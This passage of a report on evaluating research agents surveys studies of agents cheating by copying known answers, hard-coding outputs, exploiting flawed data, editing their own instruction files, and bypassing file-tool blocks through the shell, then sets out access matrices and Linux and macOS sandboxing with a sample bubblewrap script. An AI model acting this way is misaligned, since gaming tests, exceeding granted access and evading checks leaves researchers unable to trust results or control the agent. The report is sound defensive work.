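CAISI counted only successful solutions that a person had confirmed, and it found that failed attempts at cheating were much more common. Other researchers count every attempt. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine recent agents difficult assignments and planted clues that led to existing answers, such as a colleague's protein designs or another candidate's story. Agents were counted as cheating if they tried to open the answer, but not if they only found a clue. Average rates across ten kinds of task ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. A few of the tasks measure other behaviour, such as adjusting a forecast to please the user, so these averages are not pure copying rates.

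| Study | Situation | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Published bug fixes, with open web and git history | Retrieving the known fix | 63% of successful runs |
| CAISI | Published bug fixes, with open internet and older models | Solving a task with newer code | 0–0.4% of tasks, depending on the model |
| Lin | Questions about code in the workspace | Any access outside the workspace | 4.2% of runs |
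| Lin | The same questions without the code | Reading files outside the workspace | 15% of runs |
| Phan and colleagues | Difficult tasks with planted clues | Any attempt to cheat | 11–78%, depending on the agent |

A laboratory should look for the study whose tasks, access and models most resemble its own, rather than average these figures. It should also check that the researchers counted the behaviour it cares about.

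### Whether telling the agent not to look is enough

The instruction Ludwig and colleagues added stopped most attempted shortcuts. Results elsewhere range from almost complete success to no benefit.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested the effect of instructions in eight situations where a model could score well by doing something its users did not want. In one, a sales assistant could meet its quota by recording invalid sales. In others, a programming problem came with an incorrect test that no honest solution could pass. Telling each model exactly which exploit to avoid lowered the rate of exploitation for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploitation dropped almost to zero in the sales task but only slightly in the programming tasks.

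Those instructions were unusually specific because the researchers had designed the exploits themselves. They expect instructions to have weaker effects in practice, where nobody can list every exploit in advance. On the illustrative server, an instruction to stay out of `/srv/runs` would not cover the tables that earlier scripts left in `/tmp`.

An experiment closer to autonomous research found a much smaller benefit. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build predictive models from data with a planted flaw. For example, the same users might appear in the training and test data, so that an agent could look up a user's typical result instead of predicting it. Such shortcuts raised the public score but failed on new users. A written rule against them lowered the cheating rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, which fell from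 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to assess whether each experiment was valid as they recorded it made no difference.

The agents in *BaitBench* exploited flaws in data rather than finished answers, so the percentages don't apply directly to copying. The wording of the instructions may also explain part of the contrast with Ludwig and colleagues. Their instruction named concrete actions, such as looking at future commits, while the *BaitBench* rule required an agent to recognise that a modelling choice was invalid.

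Phan and colleagues tried two short reminders, "Don't cheat!" and a request that the agent submit its own work. These reduced cheating substantially for some agents, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when asked to submit its own work. An agent can also state the rule correctly and then break it. After seven rejected protein designs, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's file, wrote that using it would misrepresent its abilities, and opened the file in its next command.

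Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail seems to help. In one task used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. When the prompt allowed models to skip impossible items, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) compared several approaches across eight models. A brief prohibition left some cheating in six of them. A formal policy reduced it further, and combining the policy with a way to report problems eliminated it in six.

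A laboratory should therefore tell the agent that reporting failure is acceptable, as well as stating the prohibition. But none of these measures has worked for every model. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that models still cheated some of the time after being explicitly told not to, even in simple puzzle games with a hidden solution. If the value of a result depends on the agent not having seen an answer, an instruction leaves a risk that the laboratory can't calculate in advance.

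### What raises the risk

**An answer exists and the agent has reason to think so.** Agents often look for an answer after noticing a sign that somebody has already solved the problem. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in `jq`, a data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but couldn't, because the installed copy of `jq` was newer than the fix. It concluded that a fix existed and started searching for it. Similarly, an agent working in `/srv/runs/21` could infer that there were twenty earlier runs.

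**Agents may be more likely to copy when the answer is easy to find.** The difference between web and git retrieval in Cursor's audit fits this pattern, although agents may also have preferred the web for other reasons. However, easy access alone doesn't make agents copy often. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three coding agents programming problems with a file of expected outputs in the same directory. On 145 problems that the agents could solve honestly, they hard-coded answers in at most 2.1% of cases.

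**The task is hard or impossible.** The same three agents each hard-coded answers to two to four of nine other problems (22% to 44%), where the tests were wrong or rejected valid solutions. The sample is small, but the difference is still large. The rate also depends heavily on the task. GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time on a different set of impossible problems, compared with 44% in *EvilGenie*. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

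One of the three tasks in *BaitBench* contained no pattern to find, so agents could beat chance only by cheating. Yet this task had the lowest cheating rate, at 16.3%. The agents often read the test labels despite being told not to, but the judges counted a run as cheating only if its final solution depended on the labels. The rate therefore understates how often agents looked at the answers.

Agents may leave their workspaces because they lack something they need. Lin's agents did so more often when they had no code to read, and the *ResearchGym* agent came across earlier runs' output while looking for a missing dataset. Giving each agent a complete set of materials is therefore an easy precaution.

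**Newer models tend to cheat more, with exceptions.** On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's strict harness lowered scores by less than 1 point for Opus 4.6, 1.6 to 5.1 points for Opus 4.7, and 3.8 to 9.1 points for Opus 4.8. Phan and colleagues also found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they came across an opportunity. Training is one plausible cause. In four pairs of openly available models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of exploitation by 32% to 170%.

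But a model's release date is a poor predictor of its behaviour. The GPT models in Cursor's study showed no such rise. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with no clear relationship between cheating and capability. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them.

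Cheating rates also vary between kinds of work. In *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Sol never looked for existing fixes in the software tasks, but it tried to cheat in every run of the writing and office-work tasks. A low cheating rate on a coding benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when it reproduces an economics paper.

**The prompt or settings encourage persistence.** Cursor saw more attempts when it told the model to keep working. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models exploited tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the difference was within the margin of error for half of the models. Researchers often use both for long, unattended runs.

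Run 21 on the illustrative server has most of these features, and a vague description of the methods could also make an honest reproduction difficult. Twenty transcripts from earlier runs that show no copying would give only limited reassurance. If an agent copies with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no copying in 20 independent runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%, so the laboratory could not rule out copying in one run out of eight. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs with no copying.

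## Deciding what the agent may read, write and run

An access policy lists what an agent may read, write, execute and contact. It is safer for a laboratory to allow only what the task needs than to block the path to each answer in its inventory of reachable answers, because the agent could still reach any answer the inventory missed.

### The access matrix and excess privilege

An access matrix is a table in which each cell lists one subject's rights to one object. Subjects are the people and programs that act, and objects are the files, programs and network addresses they act on. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as a pair of an operation and a resource, so reading `/srv/data` and writing to it are separate permissions.

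Excess privilege is what remains after subtracting the permissions a task needs from those the subject has:

excess privilege = permissions granted − permissions needed

The shortfall is the opposite difference, permissions needed minus permissions granted. A laboratory has to look at both excess and shortfall, because a policy that grants nothing has no excess but leaves the agent unable to work.

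Parkinson and colleagues count everything an agent can cause the system to do as a granted permission, whether the agent does it directly or through a credential or another program. For example, an agent that cannot open the reference answer can in effect read it if it can run an evaluator that prints the answer.

Permissions commonly go far beyond what a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. In another of their examples, an assistant has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, in every repository the user can access.

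Each agent and each ordinary program needs its own row of permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) compares ways of authorizing several agents that work on one task, and notes that a single policy for the whole task can't give two of them different access. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) concerns research code that a compiler must read but Claude Code should not.

### From the task to a policy

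1. State what the laboratory wants to conclude from the result. This determines which prior results the agent may read.
2. List the files the agent must open, the files it must produce and the programs it must run.
3. Start from refusal, so that anything not on the list is unavailable.
4. Grant reads by named path, and name individual files where possible.
5. Grant writes only in the workspace, and put temporary files there too.
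6. Make instruction and configuration files read-only.
7. End every grant when the run ends, and give the agent a way to request more.

Denying access by default is an old recommendation: Saltzer and Schroeder wanted access decisions to rest on "permission rather than exclusion". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely do the opposite. Software can be an exception to the rule about naming files, because whole directories of installed programs can reasonably be granted after checking them for copies of the answer.

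Data and results need narrower grants. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that had to decide whether satellite images and survey records justified a boundary change, and gave part of the work to a second agent. Before training, the main agent's model granted the second agent the entire `survey/` directory and three tools. After training, it granted only three named files and the tool for reading them, and the task still succeeded. The narrower grant would have prevented the second agent from reading an earlier run's output stored in that directory.

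Restricting an agent's tools does not limit which files it uses them on. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on tasks with explicit limits on both tools and resources such as files and records. All ten followed the resource limits less well than the tool limits. For example, Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.36 out of 1 for tools and 0.14 for resources. Agents tended to choose a sensible tool and then use it on the wrong file.

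### Why instructions should be read-only

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes agents editing their own instructions. Kepler is a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. Each workspace held the agent's instructions in a file called `AGENTS.md`. In one series of runs with a GPT model, the agents in all 26 workspaces deleted articles and other small words from this file, shortening it by about 5%. Twice, an agent also shortened the copy at the root of the repository, outside its workspace. Wu noticed and reversed those changes.

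No rule prohibited the edits, and Wu doesn't count them as cheating. But if later runs take their instructions from a shared copy, such an edit changes the experiment for all of them. An agent that deletes small words could also delete the "not" in a rule against opening earlier runs. Limiting writes to the workspace would have protected the shared copy, but the agents could still have edited their own copies, so the procedure has a separate step for instruction files.

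Kepler also had problems with read access. One agent read all 2,172 lines of the source code for the game it was playing and scored a perfect 100, compared with 46.91 in a clean rerun. Wu moved the source code out of the workspaces, but agents could still read it because they had access to the rest of the computer.

In another experiment, six agents were supposed to work without Kepler's tools so that Wu could measure how much the tools helped. All six found the tools elsewhere in the repository. Three copied them, and the others wrote short programs that ran them. Wu had to withdraw the published conclusion that the harness gave roughly no advantage. In a controlled comparison, the policy therefore has to block access to the tools or methods under test as well as the answers.

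### Expiry and requests for more access

An agent may discover during a run that it needs another file. Parkinson and colleagues propose giving it a small baseline of permissions and letting it gain others within limits its owner has set in advance. Each added permission expires after a fixed time. They have not yet tested the design.

An agent accumulates permissions if they never expire. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) simulates agents that keep old approvals, and finds that attackers succeed less often when each approval covers a narrower resource. Tying approvals to the current task stopped the attacks completely, but users had to approve the same action again for each new task. The repeated approvals are a small burden for a laboratory, because a run already has a clear end.

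Making permissions expire is less useful against copying than against damage. Once write permission ends, the agent can't make further changes, but anything it has already read stays in its prompt after read permission ends. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat a session as exposed to sensitive data until the system discards the agent's context. This makes the order of grants important. If a laboratory wants to have the agent compare the table it produced with the published one, the laboratory can store the agent's final table where the agent can't change it and only then grant access to the paper.

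Permission requests should go to someone who knows what the run is meant to show. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, so a prompt alone is a weak check. In an unattended run, the harness can refuse and record the request, and the agent can report what it could not do. The researcher would also learn from a request for `/srv/runs/07` that the agent had gone looking for earlier work.

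### The matrix for the illustrative server

Suppose run 21 is an independent reproduction, so the agent may use the dataset and the methods description but no prior result. In the table, r means read, w means write, x means execute, and a dash means no access. The second column applies to every program that runs as `lab`, including the agent and the evaluator.

| Object | Before, any program | After, agent | After, evaluator |
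|---|---|---|---|
| Installed software | r, x | r, x | r, x |
| Original files in `/srv/data` | r, w | r | – |
| Other files in `/srv/data` | r, w | – | – |
| Task and methods description in `/srv/runs/21` | r, w | r | – |
| Rest of `/srv/runs/21` | r, w, x | r, w, x | r |
| `/srv/runs/01` to `/srv/runs/20` | r, w, x | – | – |
| `/srv/paper` | r, w, x | – | – |
| `/srv/eval` | r, w, x | – | r, x |
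| Shared git repository | r, w | – | – |
| Shared `/tmp` | r, w | – | – |
| Home directory of `lab` | r, w, x | – | – |

The agent starts with 30 read rights, counting each earlier run separately. It needs four of them: the software, the original data, its instructions and the rest of its workspace. The new policy removes the other 26.

A policy that only confined writing to the workspace would remove 27 of the agent's 29 write rights but none of its 26 excess read rights.

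The count of excess rights depends on how finely the table divides the files, and it is a checklist rather than a measure of risk. A policy that left only `/srv/eval` readable would reduce the excess from 26 rights to one, but the agent could still open the reference answer.

The table covers files, but the inventory also included the list of running programs, the evaluator's messages and the internet. For run 21, the agent should see only its own programs, get no correct values from the evaluator and have no internet connection. Any packages it needs should be on the machine before it starts.

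Another task would need a different matrix. If the agent had to re-run the original authors' code, for example, its rights to read and execute that code in `/srv/paper` would no longer be excess privilege.

### What coding agents restrict by default

The agent in the code editor Zed restricts writing more tightly than reading, as Codex and Claude Code do. The table compares what the three agents' shell commands can access under default settings, except that Claude Code's optional sandbox is turned on.

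| Agent | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Files almost anywhere | The workspace |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The whole computer except certain denied directories | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added |
| Zed's agent, in its sandbox | Most of the filesystem, including git data | Open project directories, except git data, and a temporary location |

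Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation describes a careful design that still doesn't stop an agent from copying earlier results. The sandbox blocks network access until the user approves it, and the documentation recommends approving one host or one path at a time. The sandbox also prevents commands from changing a repository's git data, even when the user has approved writing everywhere else. But commands can read the git data, including any later commits.

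Zed's five settings for permanent permissions allow more network access, allow more writing or turn the sandbox off. None of them restricts what the agent can read. But on Linux, the sandbox replaces the shared `/tmp` with an empty one, so opening `/srv/runs/21` as a Zed project on the illustrative server would cut the agent's excess read rights from 26 to 25.

The sandbox covers Zed's own agent but not other agents that run inside the editor. If the Linux program the sandbox depends on is missing, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and show a warning, which nobody may see during an overnight run.

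Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks each action, similarly guards more against damage. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) offered it actions that a task did not need and recorded which ones it allowed. They weighted each action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded actions by weight but 54% by simple count, so many of the actions it allowed were in the low-harm categories that include reads. Those weights suit work such as banking, but in an independent reproduction, reading the reference answer should have the highest weight because it can invalidate the whole result.

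A laboratory that uses any of these agents therefore has to add read limits itself, usually through the operating system.

### Who should write the policy

The person who sets the task is the obvious choice to write the permission policy, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users seldom list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* suggests either inferring the policy from the user's request or having a system administrator write it. A laboratory is better placed than most users to write a policy, because it knows where its earlier results are and can reuse one policy for many runs of the same task.

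A formal rule language makes a policy precise enough for a program to check. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule may let an agent send messages only to one named person. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program, which uses logic rather than a language model, checks whether each change would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval, as only 6% of changes did in the tests. Progent applies the others automatically.

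Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, files and other data that an agent reads. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when it approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero.

These results don't show that Progent would prevent copying. The AgentDojo tests let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely, and an earlier result would often look non-sensitive. Rules about arguments are also harder to write for a shell, where the argument can be an entire program. The Qwen team's command filter had the same problem.

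In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, models working on their own had to write a policy for each of 120 terminal tasks, specifying which files an agent should be able to read, write or execute. Tu and Tu (2026) summarise the results in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, writing that even frontier models can withhold access that a task needs while granting access that it does not.

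Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how often models grant unnecessary permissions or withhold necessary ones, using 100 descriptions of office tasks and 15 possible permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission on 42% of the tasks and withheld a necessary one on 11%. A much smaller model that Noyan trained for the purpose made the same errors on 23% and 21% of the tasks, respectively. Neither model met the deployment standard Noyan had set in advance.

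Noyan's smaller model most often erred by granting too much read access. At the recommended setting, 58% of its unnecessary grants were permissions to read databases, email and an internal wiki. A model that drafts a policy for a research agent may make the same mistake, especially if it is given only the task and isn't told which directories contain answers.

Even so, inferring permissions from the task was much better than relying on a person's role. In Noyan's test, limits based on each department's role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the smaller model's predictions raised this to 84.4%. In both cases, the tasks needed some of the permissions that were removed.

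Sharma and colleagues compared several kinds of policy on AgentDojo. A model made auto mode's decisions and wrote Progent's rules. The researchers built the two lists from the benchmark's own solutions.

| Policy | Unneeded actions allowed, by weight | Needed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 35.5% | 100% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90% |
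| List of permitted tools with exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% |

The exact list allowed about as many needed actions as Progent and far less unneeded access. Few people could write such a list for an open-ended task, because they would have to know the solution in advance. For a reproduction with one dataset and one methods description, a person can get fairly close to an exact list by naming the files.

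Policies that depend on a model can also vary between runs. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the same tasks on five systems, 2% to 9% of the decisions changed. If a laboratory generated a new policy for each of twenty runs, some agents might have access that others lacked, and their results would not be comparable. The laboratory should generate the policy once, have a person check it against the inventory of answers, and use the saved version for every run.

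An experiment can then show whether the draft still grants too much. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and reruns the same task from the same starting point. If the output still passes the tests, the task did not need that permission. The method was designed to detect malicious instruction files for coding agents. In the paper's evaluation, it caught all 314 malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

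Research runs cost more and their results vary more, so a laboratory would probably test only the permissions it has doubts about, with several runs for each. If the score drops when the agent loses access to a directory, the directory may contain something the task needs, or the agent may have been copying earlier results from it. Someone has to check what the agent read there before restoring access.

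## Enforcing the policy with the operating system

An access policy has no effect until a program checks each request against it. The harness can check when it receives a tool call, or the kernel can check when a program tries to open a file. Harness checks are easier to write, but an agent with a shell can often get around them.

### Why a check in the file tool is not enough

Many harnesses give an agent both a file tool and a shell. The file tool takes a path, so the harness can check that path against the policy and refuse the request if the policy forbids it. The shell takes a command, which may be an entire program, and the harness can't reliably tell which files the command will open. If the file tool refuses to open `/srv/runs/07/results.csv`, the agent can run `cat` on the same path in the shell.

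*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI by having each try to write a file outside its workspace. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write even in the most permissive mode, but in that mode a shell command could write to the same place under all three harnesses.

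Gemini CLI also ran the test five times with a real model. The agent wrote the file through the shell every time, in four cases after the file tool had rejected the write. Switching tools is a normal response to an error, so the agent may not have been trying to evade a rule.

The tests covered writing files, but a shell command that reads a file bypasses the file tool in the same way. Li and colleagues found a similar gap in network access. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the host they were contacting, but shell commands under all three harnesses reached an internal host unchecked. Agents also passed their permissions to any agent they started.

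The paper evaluates such defences using three criteria from a 1972 report by James Anderson. A check should apply to every access, be protected from changes by the program it governs, and be simple enough to verify. A rule in the prompt meets none of these criteria, and a path check in one tool fails the first. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly argues that sandboxes work only if they cover every relevant effect. The kernel is a better place for the check because programs normally have to go through it to open a file, whichever tool started them.

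### Separate accounts and file permissions

An operating system can keep an agent from reading a file in two ways. It can refuse to open the file, in which case `cat` prints "Permission denied", or it can leave the file out of the agent's view of the disk, in which case `cat` prints "No such file or directory". A refusal can confirm that the file exists, which may prompt the agent to search for another copy.

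An administrator can run the agent under its own account, `agent`, and set the permissions on `/srv/eval` and `/srv/paper` so that only the `lab` account can open them. If the agent then tries to read the reference answer, the kernel denies access.

A single account for all agents doesn't separate their runs, because `agent` would own the output of both run 7 and run 21. The laboratory needs either an account for each run or a script that transfers ownership of each finished directory to `lab`. Even then, the agent may see the names of earlier runs if it has permission to list `/srv/runs`.

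Separate accounts require an administrator to set them up but no new software, and they don't slow the agent down. They still share the network, usually the list of running programs, and any file that every account can read, which often includes files that other programs leave in `/tmp`. Separate accounts do protect the environment variables of running programs, which may contain passwords. Li and colleagues found that under all three harnesses, a process could read these variables from another process run by the same user.

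### Mount namespaces and bubblewrap

A mount namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the file tree, which can leave out some files. Bubblewrap, the tool that Cloos and colleagues used for their simulated island, starts with an empty tree and adds only the files and directories named on its command line. If the command line doesn't include `/srv/runs/07`, a process inside the sandbox has no path to it.

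Bubblewrap can also hide programs running outside the sandbox and remove its network connection. The sandbox still shares the computer's kernel and everything that someone has mounted, meaning attached to its file tree. The Bubblewrap developers emphasise that the protection depends entirely on the arguments. For example, Zed recommends this command for checking that bubblewrap works:

`bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo "working"`

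The command creates a sandbox that mounts the whole disk as read-only. A program inside it can't change any files, but it can still read every earlier result that the account could read.

Most Linux distributions offer bubblewrap as a package, and running it doesn't normally require administrator rights. But it relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets ordinary users create sandboxes and that some systems restrict. Ubuntu introduced such a restriction in version 23.10. According to Zed, Ubuntu has included an exception for bubblewrap since version 25.04, but an administrator may have to install one on older versions.

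### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a process give up some of its own access. Before the agent's shell starts, a launcher lists the directories the shell may use and the permitted actions in each. The kernel then enforces this list on the shell and every program it starts, and none of them can remove the restriction. Opening a file outside the listed directories fails with "Permission denied".

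A Landlock policy can easily prevent an agent from damaging files but still let it copy them. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), Landlock denies only the kinds of action that the policy lists as handled. A policy that handles writing but not reading leaves every earlier run readable. Permission to read a directory also covers everything below it, and the same set of rules can't exclude a subdirectory. Granting `/srv` therefore also grants `/srv/eval`, so the launcher should list `/srv/data` and `/srv/runs/21` separately, or name individual files.

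Landlock can't yet block requests for information about a file, such as its size. An agent that guesses the path of the reference answer could therefore confirm that the file exists, but could not open it. Landlock also doesn't restrict files that were already open when the rules took effect, so the launcher should not pass any open results files to the shell.

Landlock doesn't require administrator rights, but it has to be enabled in the kernel, which has included it since Linux 5.13. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection the kernel offers, and the sample code continues without a sandbox if the kernel offers none. That is sensible for an ordinary application, but a laboratory should stop the run, because an unrestricted agent would not produce a comparable result.

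*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes the stricter approach. It combines Landlock with other kernel features and will not run on kernels that lack the Landlock functions it needs. It behaved as intended in all ten of Wang and Zheng's access and resource tests, and Python and common build tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories. Sandlock can also tighten restrictions while a program is running, so a laboratory could allow network access during package installation and remove it before the analysis begins.

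*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) recommends Landlock for science gateways, where researchers run software on shared computers. An application can apply Landlock's restrictions itself, without a system administrator. In the paper's tests, Landlock blocked attempts to list directories outside the permitted set. The version tested could not block UDP, one of the internet's main protocols, so the paper also used a system-call filter.

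### System-call filters

A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or create a network connection. Linux's seccomp feature lets a process install a filter that allows or blocks these calls, and its child processes inherit the filter.

A filter can't enforce a list of permitted files. To open a file, a program stores the path in memory and passes its address to the kernel. The filter receives the address but can't read the path stored there, so it can't distinguish `/srv/data` from `/srv/eval`. It could refuse every request to open a file, but then almost no program would run.

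System-call filtering can supplement a sandbox, for example by blocking a type of network connection that Landlock doesn't cover on an older kernel, though it "isn't a sandbox" itself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. A filter needs no administrator rights, but writing one requires detailed knowledge of system calls, so most laboratories would do better to use a tool that already includes a filter.

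### Seatbelt on macOS

Apple's Seatbelt restricts what a program can do according to a profile, a list of rules applied when the program starts. A forbidden file stays in its usual place, but the kernel blocks attempts to open it. Seatbelt comes with macOS, so most of the work is writing the profile.

Zed's Seatbelt profile leaves the filesystem readable, so a laboratory would need a stricter one. The agent can also use the Mac's background services unless the profile blocks them. Zed allows only the services that development tools need, because some of the others could start programs outside the sandbox.

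### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container gets its file tree from an image, a packaged set of files that usually includes a small Linux installation. Host files are absent from the container unless someone mounts them. The container still shares the host's kernel, and it also shares any storage attached to it, so mounting `/srv` would expose every answer on the illustrative server.

Containers take more work than bubblewrap because someone has to build and maintain the image. The bubblewrap developers warn that ordinary users who can control tools such as Docker can easily gain full administrator access to the host. Docker's "rootless" mode avoids running Docker as administrator, but needs extra configuration.

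gVisor puts another program between the container and the host's kernel. This program handles most system calls itself, which reduces the agent's contact with the host but can slow down some software or prevent it from working. A microVM, such as Firecracker, goes further and gives the agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel and disk. It needs hardware virtualization, which some rented or shared machines don't offer.

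Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs when users who don't trust one another share hardware and some may be hostile. An agent finding an old results table is a different problem. A simple bubblewrap sandbox without access to the laboratory's shared storage would protect the reference answer better than a microVM with that storage attached.

The table compares the mechanisms. The start-up times are Wang and Zheng's approximate figures, and the figure for Landlock is for their own tool.

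| Mechanism | A file outside the policy | What stays shared | Set-up and start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Refused | Network, usually the process list, files open to all accounts | Administrator sets accounts and permissions; no added delay |
| Bubblewrap | Absent | Kernel and anything mounted | Package and user namespaces; 30 ms |
| Landlock | Refused, but the agent may confirm that it exists | Kernel and anything the rules don't cover | Enabled kernel and a launcher; 6 ms |
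| System-call filter alone | Opens normally | All files the account can read | Specialist filter |
| Seatbelt | Refused | Anything the profile allows | Included in macOS; needs a profile |
| Container | Absent | Kernel and mounted storage | Image and container software; 300 ms |
| gVisor | Absent | Mounted storage | Image and compatible software; 200 ms |
| MicroVM | Absent | Hardware and attached storage | Disk image and hardware virtualization; 100 ms |

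Container start-up time rarely matters for research. Even if a harness started a new container for each of 1,000 commands, the delays would total about five minutes, and keeping one container open for the whole run avoids most of that.

For a laboratory with a single Linux server, bubblewrap is a good first choice because unlisted files are absent from the sandbox and it needs no container image. Landlock is a reasonable alternative where user namespaces are unavailable. Combining mechanisms can protect against configuration mistakes and flaws in the sandbox. For example, bubblewrap opens files with the permissions of the user who started it, so if the agent runs under a separate account that can't read `/srv/eval`, mounting that directory by mistake won't expose its contents.

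### A configuration for the illustrative server

This example Bash script applies the policy for run 21, using options described in Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page. It assumes that the dataset is a single file called `survey.csv`, that the workspace already contains a `tmp` directory, and that the server keeps programs and libraries under `/usr`, as is common on Linux.

```bash
sandbox=(
  bwrap
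  --unshare-all        # no network, and no view of outside programs
  --unshare-user       # required by the next option
  --disable-userns     # no further user namespaces from inside
  --die-with-parent    # stop if the harness stops
  --new-session        # disconnect from the harness's terminal
  --clearenv           # remove passwords and keys from the environment
  --setenv PATH /usr/bin
  --setenv HOME /work

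  # Installed software, read-only
  --ro-bind /usr /usr
  --symlink usr/bin /bin
  --symlink usr/lib /lib
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64
  --proc /proc
  --dev /dev

  # The dataset, read-only
  --ro-bind /srv/data/survey.csv /srv/data/survey.csv

  # The workspace, writable, with read-only instructions
  --bind /srv/runs/21 /work
  --ro-bind /srv/runs/21/task.md /work/task.md
  --ro-bind /srv/runs/21/methods.md /work/methods.md

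  # Private temporary files, kept with the run
  --bind /srv/runs/21/tmp /tmp

  # Make the rest of the sandbox's root directory read-only
  --remount-ro /
  --chdir /work
)

"${sandbox[@]}" bash
```

The script doesn't mount the earlier runs, the paper, the evaluator or the home directory of `lab`, so they are absent. It mounts the dataset file rather than all of `/srv/data` because earlier runs may have saved estimates elsewhere in that directory. The `data` link still works, but `ls data/..` now shows only the `data` directory.

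Bubblewrap applies its options in order, so the options that make the instruction files read-only have to come after the one that makes the workspace containing them writable.

Inside the sandbox, the workspace is called `/work`, so its paths no longer contain the number 21, which hinted at earlier runs. The original path still appears in the kernel's list of mounts under `/proc`, so the number is not completely hidden.

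The harness starts this shell once and sends it all the agent's commands. The harness runs outside the sandbox because it needs the network to contact the model, which means that any file tools built into the harness also run outside the sandbox. The laboratory has to disable those tools or run them through the same sandbox. Otherwise the agent could use them to open files that the shell can't. Zed's sandbox, for example, covers only its terminal and web-fetching tools.

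Some programs will probably fail at first. Python may be installed in the home directory, for instance, or a statistics package may need a file from `/etc`. The missing files should be checked for answers and then mounted read-only, without mounting the entire home directory. If a program must write next to its input data, bubblewrap's `--tmp-overlay` option can give it a temporary layer for those changes and leave the original files untouched. A run that uses a graphics processor also needs access to that device.

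Git commands will fail too if the workspace is a worktree, because the shared repository is absent. The agent needs a separate repository without the old history. The sandbox can't stop the evaluator from printing correct values in its messages, so the laboratory has to change the evaluator.

### RSI-Opt before and after file restrictions

*RSI-Opt* (Lu, Sun and Lin, 2026) describes a project that added similar restrictions after agents had begun work. One agent adjusts the optimizer, the algorithm that updates a neural network's parameters, during training. Between runs, a second agent, the meta-agent, studies the results and rewrites the first agent's instructions, notes and code library. The paper calls this package a "policy", but this report uses "strategy" to avoid confusion with an access policy.

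Twenty meta-agents worked over five generations, using results from three training tasks. The researchers held out six other tasks to test whether the final strategy also helped with unfamiliar problems. If a meta-agent saw a held-out task, it could tailor its strategy to that task, and a good result would no longer show that the strategy generalized.

At first, the agents had no network access but could read other files in the project. In the first generation, two meta-agents read example files from OPAL, a related project. One file described a task the study didn't use, and the other described a held-out task in which a network learns to classify images from training data with 10% wrong labels.

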